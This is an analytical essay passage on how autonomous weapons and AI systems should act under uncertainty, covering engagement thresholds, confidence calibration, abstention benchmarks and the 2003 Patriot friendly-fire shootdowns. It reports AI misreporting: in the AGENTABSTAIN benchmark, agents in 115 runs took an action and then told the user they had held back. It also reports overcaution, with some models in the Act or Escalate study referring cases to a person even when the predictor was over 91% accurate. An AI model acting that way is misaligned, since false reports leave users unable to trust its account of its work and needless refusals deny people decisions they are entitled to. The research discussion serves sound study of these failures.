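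The values people set for M and F can also drift. In 2013 President Obama required near-certainty, before any lethal strike on a terrorist, that no civilians would be killed or injured. PBS reports that the White House later said it was not applying that standard to the bombing in Iraq and Syria. Modirzadeh (2025), writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, describes an effort among military lawyers to prevent legal interpretations that they think would unduly limit commanders in a large-scale war. If that attitude spread, M might rise and F might fall, and weapons would fire on weaker evidence even with the same software.

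Supporters reply that a fixed threshold also implies a judgment about how bad each error is, and that this judgment is easier to challenge when it is written down. That is a good reply if someone outside the unit can see the numbers. The Pentagon removed numerical cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, and Defense Daily notes that this drew little attention. A sensible safeguard would be to have a senior authority set a minimum ratio of F to M, which a commander could raise for a mission but not lower.

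### Whether civilian lives can be traded

The law of war already requires some weighing of lives, since attackers must compare expected civilian harm with military advantage under the rule of proportionality. Schmitt and Schauss extend this reasoning to doubt about the target's identity. In their formula, an attack is justified when the value of the desired effect times its probability exceeds the value of the unintended harm times its probability. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy whatever it hits, and destroying a real target always achieves the desired effect, the formula reduces to the threshold rule.

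The second condition often fails. If destroying the launcher has only an even chance of achieving what the commander wants, M is effectively halved and the strike's threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.98. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, because nobody can put an exact number on the value of an attack's effect. They offer it as a way of thinking about uncertainty, which is not enough to justify a programmed threshold.

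In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) rejects this kind of balancing because it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or almost certainly, civilians. The warship example has this problem because a threshold of one third lets the crew fire at a track that is twice as likely to be harmless as hostile. If a missed engagement were 100 times as bad as a mistaken one, a 0.01 probability that the track is hostile would be enough to permit firing.

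Haque instead requires, at minimum, that a soldier reasonably believe the target is a combatant. The harm from each kind of error can raise the required certainty above that minimum but can't lower it below, and the weighing must treat killing as worse than letting die. Soldiers who can't reach the required certainty must hold their fire. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) argues for setting the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence and dropping the extra weight on killing as double-counting.

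If a preponderance means p above 0.5, the strike's threshold stays at 0.95 and the ship's rises from 0.33 to 0.5. With p at 0.4, the crew would have to hold fire, even though the expected harm is 40 from holding fire and 30 from firing. People who think only outcomes matter will find this hard to accept. A minimum probability still seems necessary when people may be aboard, because a commander who fires on something that is probably a friendly or civilian aircraft will struggle to claim a reasonable belief that it is hostile. Expected harm can still decide among the options that the law allows.

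### Whether crews can predict the weapon

A default that changes with the mission is harder to remember. With four sources of doubt and four phases of flight, there are 16 situations in which the munition might abort, hold or continue. An operator who forgets which default applies may wait for a query that the munition isn't set to send. Soldiers near the weapon also need to know the default, especially if they are relying on a robot to cover their withdrawal.

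The remedy is to offer a few named packages of settings, like the hold, tight and free statuses that air-defence crews use, then lock one in before launch and show it on the operator's screen. This gives up some of the precision that makes the view attractive, and it limits the changes that *Removable Defects* says designers should allow when the stakes change. For a crew under fire, though, a predictable default will often be safer than a slightly better one that surprises them.

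The commander must also know that the system will apply the costs as written. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on civilian decisions such as loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor was in the case at hand. The model then made its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a person. Some models acted when accuracy was only about 54%, while others usually referred cases to a person even above 91%. A model's size did not predict its threshold for acting.

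Telling the models the costs was not always enough. When an error cost four times as much as a referral, the right threshold was 75%. One small model chose correctly 62% of the time without being told this cost ratio, only 64% when told it, and 79% when also allowed to reason at length. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained it to write out the cost calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision that wasn't in its training. When they removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. Software that recognises trucks works differently, but a commander should still ask for tests showing that changing F and M changes what the weapon does.

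## Whether the machine's stated confidence can be trusted

The threshold rule compares p, the probability that a target is valid, with a number the commander chose. The weapon uses a score from its software in place of p, so the rule works only if the score is a good estimate of p. Any default triggered by falling confidence similarly depends on the score dropping when the software is wrong. If the software mistakes a milk tanker for a valid target and keeps scoring it at 0.93, the munition's abort routine never starts.

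### Where a score of 0.93 comes from

Most image-recognition software is a neural network, a program that gets its internal settings from training on labelled examples. The network computes a raw score from the pixels for each category it was trained on. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

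Suppose the munition's network has three categories and gives a truck raw scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for tank transporter and 0.3 for milk tanker. The softmax function converts these into confidences of about 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. Raw scores of 1, −2 and −2.7 would produce the same confidences, because only the gaps between the scores matter. A truck with strong signs of being a launcher can therefore get the same confidence as one with only weak signs of being any of the three. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) points out that strong evidence and a lack of evidence can both produce a high score in the detectors that forces use against drones.

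Since the network's outputs must add up to 1, it has to divide that total among launcher, transporter and tanker even when the object is a fire engine. Some detectors score each category separately, so all the scores can be low at once. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that they will be low for a kind of object missing from the training images.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, testers run the software on images whose right answers they know and group its judgements by stated confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its judgements that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group. Here are invented results for 1,000 judgements:

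| Range of scores | Judgements | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is (500 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.05 + 200 × 0 + 100 × 0.10)/1,000, or 0.07. Even this seemingly small error can mislead a commander. A munition with an engagement threshold of 0.8 acts only on the top two groups. Their average confidence is 0.92, so a commander would expect about one wrong target in 13, but the actual figure is about one in six.

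A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful either. If software gave every judgement a score of 0.77, the overall accuracy in this example, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone tell correct judgements from wrong ones.

A real detector shows a milder version of the problem. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, combined visible and thermal cameras to spot drones, with a calibration error of only 0.057. They checked whether the detector's uncertainty was higher when it had put the drone in the wrong place. In a random pair of one failure and one success, the failure had the higher uncertainty about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a separate estimate of the uncertainty in the drone's position, the figure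 was 74%. The well-calibrated number mainly measured whether a drone was present, so it was a poor guide to where the drone was. A weapon's designers could make the same mistake by testing the calibration of one judgement and basing the default on another.

Testers must also decide what counts as a correct detection. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) uses infrared images taken from drones, in which a person fills about 0.09% of the picture. The detector draws a box around each person, and the usual test divides the area shared by this box and the true box by the total area they cover. A score below 0.5 counts as a miss. If the true box is 4 pixels wide and 12 tall, a box of the same size that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically scores 0.30, although it is visibly on the person. The same offset on a 32-by-96-pixel box scores about 0.87.

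A common remedy for bad calibration penalises the network during training whenever its confidence differs from its correctness. With the usual test of correctness, the remedy lowered the confidence of good detections. Calibration error rose from 0.0689 to 0.0761 in the images where people stood out least from the background, and it rose in the clearer images too. Zhang and Su reduced the error by scoring boxes on how far apart they were instead. A munition with the uncorrected detector would break off some attacks on real targets unnecessarily.

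### Coverage and selective risk

Abstention means declining to give an answer or take an action because confidence is too low. Researchers describe a system that can abstain by its coverage, the share of cases it acts on, and its selective risk, the share of those cases it gets wrong. The invented test gives these figures:

| Lowest score the system acts on | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
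| No limit | 100% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 15% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 gives up 200 judgements but hardly reduces the error rate, because so many of the errors have very high scores.

Correcting the scores wouldn't help with this, because it would change the top group's 0.95 to an accurate 0.85 but leave the judgements in the same order, with the same errors at the top. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, explains why calibration alone can't repair a bad ranking. In the earlier strike on a parked launcher, p had to exceed 0.95. After correction, no group in this test reaches 0.95, so the munition should never attack. That is the right outcome for this software, but the commander would have a weapon that is useless for the mission.

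### Noisy pictures and unfamiliar objects

Smoke, rain and distance make a picture noisy. A network usually handles this reasonably well, because its training images included some poor ones, which it scored less decisively. Unfamiliar objects are a different problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard distinction between uncertainty that comes from unfamiliarity, which more training data can reduce, and uncertainty that comes from noise, which more training data generally can't. A munition may still get a clearer picture by looking again from a better angle.

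A classifier can give an unfamiliar object a high score. Suppose one separates launchers from milk tankers by length alone. At 10 metres the odds are even, and each extra metre multiplies the odds of "launcher" by 2.72. A 12-metre launcher gets a score of about 0.88. A 16-metre timber lorry, which was not in the training data, gets 0.998. The lorry scores higher than the real launcher because its length is even less like a tanker's, and the classifier has only those two labels.

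Neural networks use thousands of features, but they still learn mainly to separate the categories in their training data. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) notes that software for recognising drones by their radio signals typically assumes that the training data included every type it will encounter. Such software would label an enemy's new drone as one of the types it already knew.

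*TRAPSBench* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that handle both pictures and text, which abstain far more readily when a wall or tunnel visibly blocks the view than when information is missing from a scene that looks normal, such as a video that stops early. A default triggered by low confidence would probably likewise start when smoke covers the truck, but not when the truck is clearly visible and its type is unknown.

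### When conditions change

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) made overconfidence a standard topic. It found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but often badly calibrated, and that a simple correction after training fixed much of the problem. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested such corrections under distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from those the model was trained or tested on. It found that calibration got worse as the shift grew, including for models that were well calibrated on familiar data.

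The most relevant recent study for weapons is Shaya (2026), *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of these pictures showing ten military vehicles, and networks now identify about 99% of them correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of each picture, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the surrounding ground was evidently enough to identify many of the vehicles.

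Shaya then used a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle. Training used simple scenes of sandstone and bare soil, while testing used factories, streets and woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| What the pictures contained | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and background | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
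| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes the network did better without the background, so what it had learned about the ground was causing errors. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more in the standard tests and scored only 16.8% in the new scenes. An acceptance test on a familiar range would not have revealed these failures.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in training, averaging 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya also tried a library with gaps, in which 30 vehicle types had training pictures at the test angle and ten had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly named 9% of the test pictures of those ten, compared with 22.4% when no type had training pictures at the test angle. It labelled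 89.5% of them as one of the other 30 types. It recognised those 30 fairly well, at 68.6%, so someone who tested only them would have thought the network was competent at that angle.

A military library is likely to have such gaps for the enemy's newest vehicles, which few people have photographed, and perhaps for local civilian trucks, which nobody thought to include. Shaya describes the result as confident misidentification. However, the study counted labels but didn't report confidence scores, and the network had no "unknown" label. The study is strong evidence that recognition can fail badly outside the training conditions, but weaker evidence that the confidence score would stay high during such a failure.

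*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in new conditions, says that a detector may become overconfident or underconfident, and that this can vary by object type, size and region. A single correction for the whole battlefield may therefore not be enough. Ordinary changes, including in lighting, camera angle and road layout, make vehicle detectors perform worse, according to *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors at the US Army Research Laboratory.

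A detector can also miss an object entirely. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector trained on one set of road scenes and tested on another, where most of its errors were misses. A missed object gets no confidence score, so no score can fall below a threshold. A ship's gun would then hold fire without reporting low confidence.

### Tests of language models that should stop

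*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, stop when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and file management. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree, which means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

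The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Stronger models have come out since. On average, the models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should act but only 59.1% when they should abstain. They did worst when the evidence conflicted, getting 28% of pairs right. When the reason to stop came up partway through a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back.

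A buyer can learn little about whether a model will stop from how well it performs the task. Liu and colleagues call acting and abstaining largely independent abilities. Across models and types of problem, better scores for acting went with slightly worse scores for abstaining, but the correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had improved at acting and lost some ability to abstain.

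Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that abstention tends to fail when a model's measured uncertainty is low rather than high. One of their methods has a model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. One model had almost no measured uncertainty on many trivia questions, but it got some of them wrong, and no threshold on that measure can separate those wrong answers from the right ones.

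As a result, abstaining on uncertain answers could reduce the error rate only so far. On biomedical questions, another model had to withhold nearly all its answers to get its error rate down to 15%. Adding a second signal, from a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer would be correct, generally helped. The four models were small and the questions were short, so larger models may behave differently.

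Giving a model an explicit threshold may not help much either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open language models that were told to answer only when their chance of being right exceeded a stated number. Raising that number from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate from 20% to 91%. A tester who counted only abstentions would have mistaken the effect of the wording for caution.

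These tests do not measure how often a munition would attack the wrong truck. The models worked with text and software tools, not seekers or radars, and without a six-second deadline. A network that recognises vehicles computes its confidence differently, and engineers can set its threshold directly in code, which the wording of an instruction cannot change. The tests are more relevant to language models that help people choose targets. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) tests a model of this kind on the same military radar pictures and suggests that an AI assistant could detect objects and label images for analysts.

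The paired design would also suit weapons tests. A tester could fly the munition at a launcher and then at a similar truck in the same place, and count the pair as a success only if the munition attacked the launcher and broke off from the truck.

### Remedies and what they assume

| Remedy | What it does | What it assumes | How combat may break the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Adjusts the scores to match past accuracy | Past images resemble new ones | The season, terrain or enemy equipment changes |
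| Ensemble | Compares several networks and treats disagreement as doubt | The networks make different mistakes | They all learned from the same images |
| Conformal prediction | Gives a set of possible labels with a known success rate | New cases come from the same mix as the test cases | The mix of vehicles and scenes changes during the war |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Flags objects unlike the training images | New objects look measurably different | A new vehicle shares most of its features with an old one |

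The most common form of recalibration divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the truck's raw scores become 2, 0.5 and 0.15, and its confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.72. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that corrections fitted on familiar data fail when conditions change or objects are unfamiliar. Refitting requires new labelled images, which are hard to get when the vehicles are behind enemy lines. Even a successful correction may be of limited use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that in one test on foggy street scenes, recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still located objects less well. A munition with accurate confidence scores in fog would correctly abort more often.

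An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing as one network, so Suttorp and colleagues consider ensembles a poor fit for systems that must respond in real time. Rabanser's thesis describes a method that takes less computing to train, which compares versions of a single network saved at different stages of its training. But agreement between networks means little if they share a flaw. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points, and the results with the vehicle removed were nearly the same each time. An ensemble of those three could agree on the wrong vehicle because all of them rely on the same patch of ground.

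Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee. Suppose engineers want a set of labels that contains the right one 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled images that the network wasn't trained on, and for each they record 1 minus the network's score for the right label. They then find the 90th smallest of these numbers. If it is 0.70, the set for a new image includes every label that scores at least 0.30. A system can then act when the set has exactly one label and abstain otherwise, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains.

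This gives an odd result for the two earlier dives, where "launcher" scored 0.55. If the other 0.45 is all on "milk tanker", the set contains both labels and the munition abstains. If the 0.45 splits into 0.25 for a tank transporter and 0.20 for a recovery vehicle, the set contains only "launcher" and the munition attacks. The 90% guarantee is an average over all images, most of them easier than this one, so it doesn't mean that this attack has a 90% chance of being right.

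The guarantee also requires the new image to be, in effect, drawn at random from the same pile as the 99. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which applies the method to landing aircraft, calls this a minimal assumption. That may be true of runways, which rarely change, but an enemy's vehicles and hiding places change from week to week. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) warns that the sets can be inaccurate after such a shift, and that reliable reference data may be difficult or impossible to collect.

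Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are designed for cases like the timber lorry, but they need a threshold of their own. In radar recognition, engineers usually tune this threshold on a few test samples. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that the threshold becomes less accurate as more new kinds of target appear, until it no longer filters them out. Golovchits and colleagues tried a network that produces a separate measure of how little evidence it has. Among confident detections, which are the ones an engagement threshold lets through, this measure ranked errors slightly worse than the ordinary score did, at 0.82 against 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

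A more promising approach is to add checks that don't use the score. The munition's computer can work out its viewing angle, so Shaya suggests comparing that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle and referring the case to an analyst if the gap is large. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies the same principle to language-model agents. Its system pauses when a specific requirement is missing, such as an authorisation or a verified fact, however confident the model is. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios, the system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and stayed usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where the action was authorised. Testers can confirm that the triggers for such checks work, as with the snapped mooring cable on a 1907 sea mine, but the checks can't catch an error that nobody thought to list.

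### Following the score over time

A camera might give the munition ten confidence scores a second, or 80 during an eight-second dive. Suppose glare or blur gives each frame a 2% chance of scoring below 0.8, even when the target is a real launcher. If a single low frame triggers the abort, about 80% of good dives will end early. If the trigger requires three low frames in a row, and the dips are independent, fewer than one good dive in 1,000 will end early. Waiting for the two extra frames takes about a fifth of a second, in which the munition travels 10 metres. Real dips tend to come in clusters because smoke that covers one frame usually covers the next. Designers should therefore use recorded flights to choose the number of frames.

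Golovchits and colleagues used a rule like this to decide when to ignore a failing sensor. The rule switched the sensor off only after several uncertain frames in a row, and switched it back on once uncertainty fell below a second, lower limit. The system stayed accurate only when the rule rarely switched sensors off. Filtering can prevent needless switching, but the uncertainty estimate still has to indicate whether the sensor is failing.

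Another common filter is a running average. The munition might keep 80% of its previous average and add 20% of the newest score. If the average is 0.93, one frame at 0.40 lowers it to 0.82, still above the 0.8 threshold. If the score instead drops to 0.55 and stays there, the average falls below the threshold on the second frame.

A slow decline in the confidence score needs another test. If the score falls from 0.93 to 0.81 over six seconds, it never crosses 0.8 and changes by only about 0.002 per frame. The munition should therefore also compare the current score with the score at the time of approval, and alert its operator or start its default action if the difference stays above, say, 0.1 for half a second.

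Suppose a tracker matches each frame to the one before, and each match has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 matches in six seconds are right is about 55%. In practice, the errors are linked, because a tracker that slips onto a neighbouring truck can then follow that truck perfectly and report excellent matches until impact. Lin and colleagues show for language-model agents that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration over a whole run, and that averaging over all steps can hide overconfidence that appears late. Testers should report a munition's calibration separately for the last seconds of its dive, when it has the fewest ways to recover.

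Filtering also doesn't help the software recognise an unfamiliar object. If it misclassifies a timber lorry at 0.998 confidence in thirty frames, it may be repeating the same mistake, and counting the frames as independent evidence will lead it to assign near-certainty to the wrong label. Waiting helps when it brings new information. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) found this for road vehicles that receive hazard warnings from one another. Vehicles that waited for more reports made better decisions, but those that remained uncertain and did nothing missed more hazards than vehicles forced to decide at once.

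Designers must also decide how the system should interpret a frame with no detection. Suttorp and colleagues' software uses two cameras, and when one finds nothing, it treats this as missing information rather than evidence that no drone is there. But if the combined uncertainty is too high, the system reports the target as absent. An air-defence battery that did the same could lose track of a real missile because its evidence was weak, much as the Patriot at Dhahran did. It would be safer to report "can't tell" as a separate result.

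## What happened when Patriot batteries misidentified aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three people. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the pilot's jet. The opposite mistake had happened at Dhahran in 1991, when a Patriot battery's software ignored a real missile.

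A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. Its computer labels each track based on how it moves and whether it answers an IFF query. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of Patriot operators after the shootdowns, thinks that mode was a poor fit for Patriot, which works in lower and much busier airspace.

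Patriot batteries were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

### The Tornado, 22 March

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a nearby Patriot crew saw a symbol on their display that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query got no reply, so they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

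The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards the base also matched the rules. The British board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF check failed on both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's equipment had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The crew therefore had no reason to use the procedures for flying with a broken IFF. Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have saved the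 aircraft, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The missing IFF reply may also have been counted twice, first by the computer and then by the crew. The Ministry of Defence lists it among the characteristics the computer used to identify hostile missiles. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis (McCarthy, 2013), gives an approximate timeline in which the IFF query comes after the computer's label. If the computer had already used the missing reply to choose the label, the query gave the crew no independent evidence.

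The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different parts of the engagement. The board found that the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. The crew had time to wait if they had a minute, but perhaps not if they had less than 10 seconds.

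CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021) explains that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, so it would not fire unless an operator approved the shot, and that the operator accepted the wrong label. US investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

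### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the other crew had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*.

The accounts are less clear about what the battery was doing. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left it on automatic while they took cover, and that it had mistaken the jet for an enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the lock as preparation for firing. The Defense Science Board gives only the pilot's side, that the battery appeared to be an enemy missile site. None of these accounts explains what label the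 computer gave the F-16, what the crew could have checked or how close the battery came to firing. If Government Executive's version is right, the default was to fire, and the people meant to be able to stop it weren't at their screens.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the fighting, reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as saying that the reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". Patriot crews fired two interceptors, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one F/A-18.

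Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference with the radar created a false track and there was no missile. An interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft nearby. The official summary says the crews mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, but the Post noted that it didn't explain how they could confuse a plane with something so much faster. Hawley's account would explain that. The Army command in charge of the batteries also thought interference could have contributed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

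The second battery's report seemed to confirm the first, but if the same interference affected both radars, it added very little.

### A hold that released into automatic fire

According to Hawley, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. The computers stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted each track checked again before a launcher fired. On 2 April the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The computer was already set to engage the supposed missile, so the first available launcher fired.

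Other evidence supports part of this account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, which says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two interceptors then launched. The investigators added that the staff had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. This fits Hawley's account that an order about readiness was followed by a launch. However, the summary also describes the staff as having to launch quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire, and the Post reported that the centre ordered the launch. The details about the standby policy, the automatic mode and the director's intention all come from Hawley, who had studied the investigation's files but published his account nearly 14 years later. He is probably right about the mechanism, but what the director meant is less certain.

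Standby failed as a hold because the system was still set to fire, so lifting the hold amounted to giving the order. The loitering munition would have the same fault if it dived when an operator pressed "resume" to get its camera back on the truck. After a hold ends, somebody should still have to approve the shot. Where there is no time for that, as is often the case with incoming ballistic missiles, the control that ends the hold should at least be labelled "fire".

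An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, a recommendation Hawley considers hindsight. White's father said the interceptors destroyed the aircraft less than 10 seconds after the pilot saw them launch. Central Command, which ran the war, decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

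The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, which it reported as a ratio of 4,000 to 1. American batteries made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. In a 2007 study, Hawley put the share of friendly-fire engagements at 18% and called it unacceptable.

Patriot shot down about one in every 20,500 friendly flights, yet nearly a fifth of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. An error this rare would be hard to detect in testing. Testers would need about 61,000 flights without a mistaken shot to be 95% confident that the rate was lower than one in 20,500, which is more flights than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

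Patriot's successes matter just as much for choosing a default. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims nine intercepts in nine attempts. The Defense Science Board judged eight to be successes and the ninth a probable one, and found that ballistic missiles caused coalition forces no deaths or damage. But Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, the Arms Control Association reports, and Patriot shot down none of the cruise missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that, according to Central Command, batteries deliberately let six missiles go because of where they were going to land.

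A general rule of holding fire could therefore have led to deaths, especially from short-range rockets, which crews had to detect and engage within about 90 seconds. Of the 11 engagements, ten were against tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine of those labels were right. The eleventh was against the track wrongly labelled as an anti-radiation missile. A stricter default for that label alone, however, would not have prevented any of the nine intercepts, although it would have left batteries more exposed if Iraq had fired a real anti-radiation missile.

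### Wrong without any sign of doubt

In both shootdowns the system reported a missile, and the published findings mention no warning that the label was doubtful. Patriot's software applied the label to any track that met a list of criteria. Hawley calls such software "brittle" because it has little capacity to handle ambiguous cases.

A default that depends on falling confidence would therefore not have triggered, whether it was to abort below 0.8 or to hold and ask. The threshold rule would not have helped either, even with a realistic probability in place of the label. Nine of the 11 engagements were correct, so that probability would have been about 82%. With the one-third threshold from the earlier warship example, where the only friendly aircraft at risk had a small crew, the rule would have approved all 11 engagements.

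Hawley's 2007 study found that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot mislabelling tracks. These grounds for doubt were in test reports but did not appear on the crews' screens. Later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews were not warned about it in training.

### Triggers that don't need a confidence score

A weapon can also change its behaviour because of a fact that someone can check, such as a dead radio. The table compares some possible triggers.

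| Trigger | Tornado | F/A-18 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct link to headquarters | Present before the aircraft appeared | Absent, since the batteries were reporting to the centre | A cut-off battery may still face real missiles |
| No IFF reply | Present | Unclear | Real missiles don't reply either |
| IFF codes not loaded | Present | No evidence of it | Doesn't detect a fault in the aircraft |
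| Track stops behaving like a missile | Probably, after a delay | Unclear | Uses up time to decide |
| Friendly aircraft near the track | Only with a shared air picture | Only with a shared air picture | Needs data links the batteries lacked |

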